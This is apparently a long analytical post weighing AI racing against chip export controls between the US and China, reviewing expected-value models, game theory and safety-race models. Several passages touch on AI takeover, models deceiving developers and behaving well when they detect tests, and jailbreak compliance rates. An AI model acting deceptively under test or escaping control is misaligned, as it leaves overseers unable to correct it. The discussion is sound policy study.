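| The United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China builds it without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.723 |
| A joint international project builds it | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

These inputs reflect a modest preference for American leadership and a belief that racing makes China more dangerous. Without a race, China would take about four more years, and niplav assumed it would use them to be more careful. Racing averaged 0.754 and ceding 0.722, although niplav had expected ceding to score higher.

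The average for racing is lower than it should be on niplav's own assumptions. niplav thought China was only about a year behind the United States, and gave each country a forecast for when it would build transformative AI, with a spread of many years. The simulation drew a date from each forecast independently, so either date could vary by a decade or more and a one-year head start hardly mattered. The averages imply that the United States won only about 53 per cent of the simulated races.

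In reality, much of the uncertainty is about how hard transformative AI is to build, which would delay or speed up both countries together. niplav noticed this problem but thought it might change the result only slightly, whereas the effect appears to be larger. If the United States won 85 per cent of races, the average for racing would rise to about 0.82. On these inputs, racing beats ceding if the United States wins more than about 38 per cent of the time.

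niplav also asked how likely an attempt to set up a joint project would have to be to succeed before it was better than racing. A 10 per cent chance wasn't enough (0.748) and a 20 per cent chance was (0.774), so the post gives 20 per cent as the threshold. niplav tested only those two figures, however, and the break-even point between them is about 12 per cent. It is also very sensitive to the odds of winning. If the United States won 85 per cent of races, the attempt would need a chance of about 39 per cent.

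All these thresholds assume that a country whose attempt at a joint project fails then lets China go ahead alone. If the country could go back to racing instead, even a small chance of a joint project would make the attempt worthwhile, unless the talks significantly reduced its lead. This is similar to alesziegler's proposal to negotiate first.

#### The effect of greater pessimism

The risks in the table are lower than niplav's own estimates because they are meant to represent a typical reader's. In a footnote, niplav put the risk of catastrophe at about 55 per cent, and in the discussion afterwards gave about 60 per cent with a race and 45 per cent without one.

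The assumption most favorable to racing is that the United States is certain to win. Even then, using the post's own risk estimates, racing is worth 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.38, while ceding is worth 0.55 × 0.85, or about 0.47. Ceding therefore has the higher expected value, which reverses the conclusion in the post's title.

The verdict changed because the author thinks that racing adds 15 percentage points to the risk, not simply because the author is gloomier about American AI. The change therefore doesn't support the confidence condition. If the risk were 60 per cent with or without a race, racing would still be worth 0.38 but ceding would fall to 0.34, so racing would again be the better choice. Someone who held that view would be more pessimistic than the author overall and still favour racing. With a 45 per cent risk if there is no race, racing would be better only if it added less than about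 six points.

The model gives a rough idea of the value of a larger lead, but it doesn't estimate the value of chip controls, since a government can restrict a rival while pausing its own project, or race while selling the rival chips. With niplav's published inputs, a restriction that raised America's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and changed nothing else, would add about 0.03. A small change in the risks or in the chance of a joint project could easily have as large an effect.

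A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* is sceptical of this line of reasoning, and thinks that someone who chooses the parameters with some care can get a "sloppy" argument that racing is justified if the rivals fail to coordinate. The commenter also thinks that people who use this argument rarely sound as if they regret the race or want to find a way out. niplav's post is better than such arguments in one respect, since anyone can replace its inputs and see how the result changes.

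### When both sides reason alike

niplav's model assumes that if the United States doesn't race, China builds transformative AI anyway. Some readers objected that this is the wrong way to think about a rival who faces the same choice and may be doing the same sums.

Their objection rests on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented scores, that each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then scores Washington one point more than holding back, however likely it thinks Beijing is to hold back. Beijing can do the same calculation, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3.

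Now suppose the two governments reason so similarly that they are bound to reach the same decision. Then either both get 3 or both get 1, so a government that understood this would hold back. On this view, a one-sided calculation gives the wrong answer because it treats the rival's decision as fixed, when the rival is working through the same problem.

With these scores, holding back is better even if the similarity is imperfect, as long as the chance that the rival makes the same choice is more than two in three, whichever choice that is. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to hold back. Under causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice, only what a decision causes matters, and Washington's private reasoning doesn't cause Beijing's.

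The American and Chinese governments, however, are far from being copies of each other. Their institutions, information and positions in the race differ, so even someone who rejects causal decision theory may have little reason to expect them to make matching choices. There is also no accepted method for working out what two reasoners should do when they are only somewhat alike. With chip controls, the two governments also face different choices, because the United States is deciding whether to withhold something China needs, and China has no equivalent decision to make about American chips.

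It is also doubtful that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, an ordinary expected-value calculation can handle it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the prisoner's dilemma is only part of one of the four strategic situations.

Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, someone who counts only the effects of a decision can have good reason to cooperate if the choice is repeated. Each side can hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race from then on if the other ever races. With the scores above, holding back on these terms is worthwhile as long as there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. Cooperation can break down if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the first.

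This is worrying in a race to superintelligence. If the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, the game has a last round, and both governments may foresee it. Restraint that worked well for years could then break down when it mattered most. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar in a version of their model that runs over time, in which a state would pause until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of getting ahead of its opponent.

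The objection is right only in warning against holding the rival's behaviour fixed, and the formula can account for changes in that behaviour. If Beijing would answer American restraint with its own, a restriction lowers q by more than it would otherwise. If Beijing would answer a restriction by cutting corners, and American companies then did the same, O and T would both fall. The optimist in the table gains 0.031 from the restriction when the rival doesn't react in this way. A fall of just over 0.03 in both O and T would eliminate that gain.

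## Whether better values and institutions justify restricting a rival

When a restriction mainly affects who leads, its value depends on how much better the outcome would be if one's own side led (O) than if the rival did (T). Many supporters of American chip controls think the difference is large because the United States is a democracy and China is a one-party state. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are among the most prominent defenders of this view.

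### What supporters of a democratic lead fear

In January 2025, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. He argued that if China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his worry that China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* quotes him as saying that this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help to build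 better AI.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression deeper and perhaps permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains that rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited how far they could go, but that powerful AI might do that work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and to China's sales of such technology to other autocratic governments.

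Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, helped popularise the case for racing with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He describes the prize as a "decisive economic and military advantage", a phrase that Mateusz quotes.

Anthropic illustrates the choice with two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. In the worse one, it has left loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling cheap systems abroad.

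American models are ahead in both scenarios, although Anthropic also warns that China might overtake them. The scenarios therefore mostly compare a long American lead with a short one, and are less informative than one might expect about a world in which China comes first. In the better scenario, China reaches the level of 2028's American models in 2029 or 2030. If that is right, the restrictions would delay AI-enabled repression inside China by a year or two but not prevent it. They would do lasting good only if democracies used the extra time well. Anthropic expects them to, by setting international rules and gaining leverage over Beijing.

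Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making tools, action against distillation, and government support for exports of American AI. All three would help it commercially by weakening its competitors or enlarging its market. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent support for the company's claims about Chinese developers, though it doesn't refute the company's argument.

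### What democracies themselves may do with AI

If the objection to a Chinese lead in AI is what the Chinese government would do with it, then what an American government would do with it matters too. Amodei addressed this question in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would let democracies use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

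He identifies four tools that an autocracy could use to oppress people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI that gives rulers strategic advice. He would bar democracies from using surveillance or propaganda on this scale against their own citizens. He thinks autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses in defence, though he worries that a few people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would allow democracies to do much more against autocracies, including intelligence operations to weaken them from within.

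In his later policy essay, Amodei turns this into proposals for American law. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior human commanders, and the government could not use them against Americans. It could no longer bypass privacy protections by buying personal data in bulk from companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to advice from AI at least as capable as the government's. Countries that joined his proposed coalition of democracies would have to adopt similar safeguards. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries.

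Amodei wants independent testers to assess advanced models for four dangers, including loss of control, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. He doesn't claim that American AI is already safe. His view is closer to trusting democracies to correct their mistakes than to trusting their AI projects. Someone can hold that view without meeting the confidence condition on its outright reading.

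However, chip controls are already in force, while most of these safeguards are only proposals. Someone who supports the controls because democracies would restrain themselves is relying on laws that Congress hasn't passed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to impose any limits on it. Anthropic's paper on 2028 makes no recommendations about how democratic governments should limit their own use of AI.

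Anthropic's own business shows the difficulty. When *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic also supplied Claude to classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration officers use to find migrants. The Decoder thought this was compatible with Amodei's limits but that Anthropic's products could still help strengthen autocracy in the United States.

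### What has to be true for a lead to be worth having

Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims. Better values and institutions, such as democracy rather than one-party rule, support only the claim that it would be good for the United States to have a decisive strategic advantage.

**Whether decisive advantage is possible.** Mateusz treats Aschenbrenner's phrase and Amodei's "robust military superiority" as other names for a decisive strategic advantage. Besides America's failed wars, he gives a more extreme example of superior strength not being enough. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology but have violently resisted many attempts at contact and remain isolated. He admits that the comparison is loose, since outsiders have little to gain from persisting.

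These doubts apply to the fears about AI as well as the hopes. If AI can't give America mastery over China, it probably can't give China mastery over everyone else, which makes permanent worldwide tyranny less likely. Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by describing a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. That is easier to believe, but it implies that losing ground at any one moment would be less catastrophic.

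Supporters of racing often appeal to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and builds ever better successors. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what would trigger this, where it would stop, or whether it would yield the advantage they want in time. The longer that advantage takes to achieve, the more likely it is that unforeseen events will determine who achieves it first.

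In early 2025, Mateusz judged that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular applications of AI, which it treated as one priority among many. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the congressional commission on China had called for an American crash programme without giving evidence that Beijing was seeking decisive advantage through human-level AI. Anthropic describes the party as highly motivated to lead in AI and notes that it has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors. Both could be accurate, since a government can want to lead in an important technology without seeking to dominate the world.

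In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) thinks many American leaders take for granted that a lead in AI would spread American values. He gives two counterexamples. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and he credits skilful diplomacy with doing more than the monopoly to win the Cold War. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned its own part of it into a system of surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies.

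Drexel considers a breakaway lead unlikely, because Chinese developers tend to trail by only months and at a fraction of the cost. He fears a world full of cheap authoritarian AI that outsells slightly better American products. He adds that American AI may already be weakening democracy through deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that promote extreme content. Even so, he wants the US government to stop American firms from contributing to China's AI industry in sensitive fields. He objects to relying on a technical lead without a clear idea of what democratic AI should be for.

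Mateusz similarly complains that most supporters of racing don't explain what the United States should do after gaining an advantage. Amodei is the exception. He proposes a coalition that would offer more and more countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.

### How different the two futures would be

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tries to estimate the gap between O and T directly. He works in international AI governance, is not American, and says he has no particular expertise on China. He wanted to know whether he preferred an American lead only because of his own background.

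OscarD first discounts some familiar objections to the party. He thinks the persecution of minorities is a tragedy, but one that would affect a small part of a future population that might number in the trillions. Censorship might ease, because a government nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from criticism. Superintelligence might also let a planned economy avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, which ended in famine. He tentatively concludes that average welfare under the party might be fairly high. He admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and that people who value democracy or human rights for their own sake will judge this future much more harshly.

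His main worry is that such a future would bring less moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations, and he thinks most of this change began in the West. He expects a liberal society to keep making discoveries of this kind, and a society run by a few party leaders to make fewer. The difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could then be enormous. He blames the system of government, not Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has developed democratic institutions.

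Readers challenged several of these judgements. One asked for evidence that Western moral philosophy is stronger, given China's long philosophical tradition, and OscarD conceded that his claim was partly an impression. Another thought he treated the party's present values as fixed, even though the outlook of China's leaders has changed greatly several times in a century. He replied that superintelligence could be used to make values permanent unless those in power chose otherwise. A third cited the World Happiness Report, which ranks China 68th of 147 countries, below Taiwan but above Indonesia. That ranking is evidence against the bleakest views of life in China today, but weak evidence about life in a society transformed by superintelligence.

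The comparison also depends on whether humans keep control of the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future with American AI under human control scores 0.8, a future with Chinese AI under human control scores 0.5, and losing control of either scores 0. The gap between O and T is 0.27 if each country has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, but only 0.06 if each has a 20 per cent chance.

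So a person can be certain that democracy is much better and still have little reason to care who leads, if they think nobody is likely to control superintelligence. This explains much of the confidence condition's appeal. But a sufficiently dark view of the Chinese government can restore the gap. If a future under the party scored −0.5, because permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, the gap would be 0.26 even with a 20 per cent chance of control.

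#### Wei Dai's reply and the survey on eternal punishment

In a comment on OscarD's post, Wei Dai considered each culture's worst ideas as well as its best. He argued that utilitarianism and concern for future generations may be more common in the West, but so is the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. Someone who held that belief and controlled a superintelligence could do enormous harm.

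He also doubted that Western government would survive superintelligence. He expected an efficient economy to consist of copies of one AI, or of AIs that share its values. There would then be less pluralism than today, wherever the transition began. Groups within the West might also break away and use their own AI to govern by whatever rules they liked. Wei Dai was torn between the two futures and thought he might slightly prefer the Chinese one, despite his family's history with the party. He put more weight on his view that both would be incredibly risky if the transition came soon.

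David Althaus replied with results from a survey he had helped run in several countries. Respondents said whether they agreed, for example, that if hell didn't exist, we should create it. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of Americans, even though most people in China are atheist or agnostic.

Wei Dai also found it incredible that a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Althaus explained that this figure came from the full sample of 2,980, which included many people who weren't paying attention. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 10 per cent deserved it. Wei Dai answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the filtered data probably still contained more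 noise for China than for the United States.

Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, defended the main results. To count as a consistent endorser on the main measure, a person had to agree that hell should exist, choose "Forever" from 11 possible durations, and say that at least 1 per cent of people deserved the punishment. The share who did so was similar with or without people who had failed attention checks.

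Her point is stronger than it may look, because adding people who click at random to the sample would lower a rate of 16 per cent. About one in 11 of them would choose "Forever", and fewer would count, because they would also have to agree with the question about hell. A habit of agreeing with everything, or of choosing the last option on a list, could still inflate the Chinese figure.

If the results hold, they weaken Wei Dai's claim about the West, but they are little evidence that a Chinese-led future would be worse. The difference is a few percentage points, most respondents in both countries fell outside the group of consistent endorsers, and members of the public would be unlikely to control a superintelligence.

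### Who would control the AI

A country's values influence its AI only if the people who control the AI share those values or have to answer to people who do. In the United States, they might be company executives, or the president if the government took over the leading projects. In China, they would probably be a few Communist Party leaders. In the comments on OscarD's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if power becomes concentrated, the leaders' own values matter most, especially whether they would use AI to become wiser.

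If one person ended up with unchecked power, that person's character might matter more than their nationality, since each country has produced very different leaders. The comparison between rivals would then depend on which political system is less likely to give that power to someone cruel or reckless, and on how much that system could still restrain them afterwards.

Amodei does not assume that American institutions would provide this restraint automatically. Professional soldiers might refuse an unlawful order to act against citizens, but a fully automated drone army might obey it. He also worries about companies, and cites the East India Company and American businesses of the Gilded Age as firms that captured a state or behaved like one. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit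 Trust, that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, and Amodei says the industry should look for stronger arrangements.

Some critics think the danger is already here. Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing a dangerous technology to a military under an aggressive president. A writer at 404 Media would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but denies that these are the only options.

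In a comment on OscarD's post, Kevin Xia asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy once it had human-level AI, given recent concern about democratic decline. OscarD called that risk very real and agreed that AI could make it worse, but he still preferred a country that might become autocratic to one that already is.

His reply is right on one condition. If American democracy has an even chance of failing, and an American autocracy would score 0.5, the same as the Chinese one, then the American future is worth 0.65 on the earlier scores for AI that stays under control. That halves its advantage. If an American autocracy would score only 0.2, the American future is worth 0.5 and the advantage disappears. To prefer a Chinese lead on these grounds, a person has to think that American democracy is likely to fail and that its replacement would be worse than party rule.

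Joseph Chu suggested that a party that is still nominally communist might share out the wealth from superintelligence, while American AI companies might keep it and leave everyone else on a basic income that the companies' owners could withdraw. He accepted that the party might also keep the benefits for itself. OscarD replied that once people have no economic value to the state, they need political power to protect their interests, which requires democracy. He thought the party would probably still provide for its citizens, but was more confident that America would.

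This reply also helps explain why democratic backsliding would matter so much. American voters could protect their share only while elections still determined who held power. If a race destroyed America's democratic character, as Katzke and Futerman warn it could, Americans could therefore lose material welfare as well as liberty.

### Whether a party intent on keeping power would act sooner

The comparison so far has assumed that both countries are equally likely to keep AI under control, but an argument drawn from an interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, suggests that China might do better. The Chinese Communist Party's overriding aim is to stay in power, so it treats any independent source of power as a threat. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would be the greatest such threat. The party would therefore have a strong motive to watch for one and stop it early,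 and it can place officials in companies and order the companies to halt without new legislation. On this argument, people who think the party cares mainly about power have more reason to expect it to prevent a loss of control.

The American government, by contrast, has tended to leave AI development to private companies. It might intervene only after a public outcry, which could come too late.

In the discussion of OscarD's post, Chu cites as support an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton said he had met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of AI takeover very seriously, and that he thought China was more likely than the United States to act on it. This is evidence that the concern has reached the top of the party, but one official's remarks to a visiting scientist don't show what the leadership would do if stopping meant falling further behind the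 United States.

The main reply is that authoritarian governments are bad at hearing bad news. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials inflated their harvest figures because they were afraid to tell the truth. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who noticed a model deceiving its developers would have to report it to a superior, who might have a target to meet. If the superior ignored the warning, the engineer could be punished for making it public. An American engineer could go to the press or to Congress, at some risk to their career.

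Which country would act sooner depends partly on who can see the danger. A government that can shut a project down overnight has an advantage if the warning signs are obvious to national leaders, but engineers' freedom to speak matters more if only a few of them can see the signs. Researchers who worry about misalignment often expect subtle signs, because a capable system might behave well whenever it detects a possible test. That favours the more open society, provided its government acts on what engineers report.

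The party's desire to keep power could also make it less careful. A government that thought American superintelligence would end its rule might accept a large risk of losing control of its own AI to prevent that. It might also want powerful AI for surveillance and censorship so much that it explained away signs of trouble.

China's greater readiness to act would outweigh its worse institutions only if it made China much more likely than the United States to keep control. With the earlier scores of 0.8 for the United States and 0.5 for China, if the United States has a 40 per cent chance of keeping control, China would need a 64 per cent chance for the two futures to be equally good. The gap needed would be much smaller if Chinese rule were only slightly worse.

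OscarD, by contrast, expects a Chinese lead to be more dangerous than an American one. Most research on misalignment has come from the West, although he thinks this partly reflects the West's lead in AI research generally. Because China is behind, he expects that any lead it gained would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. He thinks the United States is more likely to have a lead long enough to let it slow down, though he is unsure that it would. Much of the extra danger he sees in a Chinese lead therefore comes from the closeness of the race rather than from Chinese values. He also recognises that if China did lead, the state would probably have centralised AI development, which could reduce racing between Chinese companies.

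### Safety practice at Chinese and American laboratories

Anthropic cites three findings that Chinese developers take less care:

- In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any results from safety evaluations, and none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common "jailbreaking" technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.
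- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models did.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and the agency that tested DeepSeek belongs to a rival government. But the difference between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to dismiss as bias, and the independent assessment supports the same conclusion.

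The jailbreaking results mainly concern misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal who gets help from a model. That danger is greater when a developer publishes the weights, since users can then remove any safeguards. The results provide much less evidence about misalignment, because a model could refuse every request for a weapon and still pursue aims of its own in a situation its developers never tested.

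How much a company publishes is better evidence of its general attitude to safety, though it might run tests without releasing the results. Anthropic itself reports that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles are concerned about AI risks, even if practice doesn't yet reflect this concern.

The comparison also doesn't show that American practice is adequate. Drexel agrees that American companies pay much more attention to ethics and safety than Chinese ones, but he thinks their statements of principle are often window dressing. Amodei wants binding rules because he thinks governments are at least a year behind the technology. The evidence supports the claim that American developers are more careful, which is enough for the comparative reading of the confidence condition, but it gives little support to the claim that they are careful enough, as the outright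 reading requires.

The effect of a restriction also depends on why Chinese developers are less careful. If they spend little on safety because they are struggling to catch up, a restriction that puts them further behind could make their practices worse. If they spend little because neither their customers nor their government demands more, a restriction would make their models less capable without changing their practices much. The published comparisons don't show which explanation is right.

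### Political bias in models

Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values", which Drexel interprets as adherence to the Communist Party's view of history and morality. If such models became the world's usual source of information, they could spread the party's version of events far beyond China. American models also have political leanings, and their developers decide how they discuss disputed subjects, but no American law requires the models to follow a ruling party's doctrine.

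This is a reason to worry about Chinese models spreading abroad, but it is weak evidence about misalignment. A model trained to avoid the subject of the Tiananmen Square massacre is doing what its developer intended when it avoids it. Training a model to mislead users about history might also make it better at deceiving its developers, as some people fear, but there is little evidence of this so far.

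Censorship is better evidence about the risk of misuse. A government that makes today's chatbots follow its doctrine would probably demand the same of a superintelligence, which could enforce the doctrine as well as repeat it. This is a strong reason to prefer an American lead if one expects developers to solve the problem of control. Someone who expects them to fail has much less reason to care, because neither the party's doctrine nor the US Constitution would bind a system beyond human control.

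## Whether a larger lead buys time for safety

Someone who expects developers to lose control of superintelligence may still see a reason to restrict a rival, because a longer lead gives their own side more time to work on safety. A developer that is months ahead can slow down to do this work without falling behind, which it couldn't do if its rival were level. On this view, the extra time matters most to people who expect their own side's project to go badly without it.

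### The argument for a margin

Shortly after DeepSeek released r1, a ChinaTalk interviewer asked Amodei how someone who had warned about racing had come to support export controls. Amodei said the two positions weren't really opposed. He argued that if the United States and China are about even, it makes sense for both to keep advancing because the technology has so much economic and military value. Each must also worry that the other's AI is unsafe and that the other will use it to dominate, which leaves them with "no options". But if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

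A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected the United States to need some of both, but speeding up leaves less time for safety work, while export controls don't. Opponents of American AI safety laws say that China will overtake America if America slows itself down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". A margin over China was the only way he could see to have both safety rules and an American lead. He was tentative about the plan and said it might be futile. His company profits when its Chinese competitors are held back.

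The argument that a larger lead buys time for safety requires confidence that the leader will use that time for safety work and that a few months of it will make a real difference, but not that American AI will go well by default.

Amodei's claim about evenly matched rivals is too strong as a general rule. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched states will both pause if they trust each other and fear catastrophe enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar for two companies that care only about profit. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. Both companies race if the danger is low and hold back without any government telling them to if it is high enough. In between, either outcome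 is possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both companies develop at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety research then lowers profit growth to 10 per cent a year. Both companies do better by slowing down if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Both countries would have to agree that the danger is large and be able to see each other's progress. If a company can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its competitor responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Amodei's doubts were about agreement on the danger. He told ChinaTalk that the evidence was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop, but that a truly convincing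 demonstration might change that. His phrase "no options" fairly describes the position of evenly matched rivals who aren't yet convinced of the danger.

### How a gap in skill turns into safety

The best-known model of this problem is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities determine what happens:

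- Skill is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's skill is a random number between zero and some upper limit. The higher the limit, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Risk-taking is how much safety a team gives up for speed. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works properly if it wins. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.
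- Enmity is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and suppose the leader considers a safety level S.

1. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability S. That is worth S × (1 − enmity) to the laggard.
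2. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap in skill by being less safe. Its safety level must be just below S − gap, so winning is worth about S − gap.
3. Cutting corners therefore pays for the laggard if S − gap is more than S × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to S × enmity being more than the gap.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets S equal to the gap divided by the enmity. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, it can be completely safe.

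With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the gap cuts that chance to 60 per cent, and a gap of 0.5 cuts it to zero. The leader wins in every case. So a restriction can be valuable in this model even if it never changes who comes first, because it raises O, the value of the outcome when one's own project leads.

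The same formula divides the gap by the enmity, so added hostility can cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. If a restriction doubled the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 but also made the rival twice as hostile, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the skill levels the teams might have. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with the upper limit on skill set at 1.

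| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity increases the risk in every case. Adding teams does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams then take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many competitors. The risk is also lower when skill matters more. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising the upper limit on skill from 1 to 2 reduces the three risks to 0, 33 and 42 per cent.

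The researchers found, to their surprise, that development is always safest when no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Teams cut corners when they know the contest is close, although they can relax when they know they are far ahead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same trade-off for states. They found that openness is usually safer than each state knowing only its own position, except when a small lead almost settles the race, and that races of that kind are usually more dangerous. This is a difficulty for anyone who supports restrictions on the grounds that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because a small lead might then settle the race.

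### A rival that stays within reach

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the better team always wins when skill is public, so a trailing team's willingness to gamble affects the leader but never directly causes a disaster. Real races are less predictable. A country that is behind might deploy a system it doesn't fully understand and get lucky, or it might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone.

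Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. They find that the state that is behind waits if it is not very capable or only moderately hostile. If it is both capable and very hostile, it deploys without waiting, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits, and that losing is half as bad for it as a disaster. If the harm from a disaster is 1, the harm from waiting is 0.5. If the laggard rushes out a system, it has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and some chance of winning, and otherwise it loses.

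The laggard gambles if its chance of winning is above the break-even point of 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, gambling has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.5, or 0.40, so it gambles. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.525, so it gives up. A restriction that reduced the laggard's chance from 30 per cent to 15 would leave it gambling, while a stronger one might make it stop.

Hostility greatly lowers the chance of winning at which the laggard gives up. If losing were 90 per cent as bad as a disaster, the laggard would gamble on any chance of winning better than about 1 per cent, so a restriction would have to remove almost all of that chance before the laggard gave up.

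A rival that has caught up can be more careful. It may get the same chance of winning from a system it understands well, with much less risk of disaster, or it can wait without being certain to lose. A restriction that left a level rival hostile and a few months behind could therefore make the world more dangerous, even though it increased the restricting side's lead.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so one side's unsafe choices could spread to the other. Players in a simple game differ greatly from governments, but the result makes it harder to assume that a rival will slow down when it falls behind.

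Whether China would be this kind of laggard depends on its chances of winning and on how Beijing sees defeat. If Chinese developers are only months behind, as Drexel thinks, they are probably capable enough to be tempted to take risks with safety. If Beijing expected defeat to end the party's rule, it might well see losing as almost as bad as a shared disaster. On those assumptions, moderate restrictions are the worst choice for safety. But if Beijing doesn't see AI as a race for supremacy, or if it fears loss of control as much as the argument from Victor Shih's interview suggests, the danger is much smaller.

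### How much a pause could achieve

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the time a leader could buy. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has already worked out.

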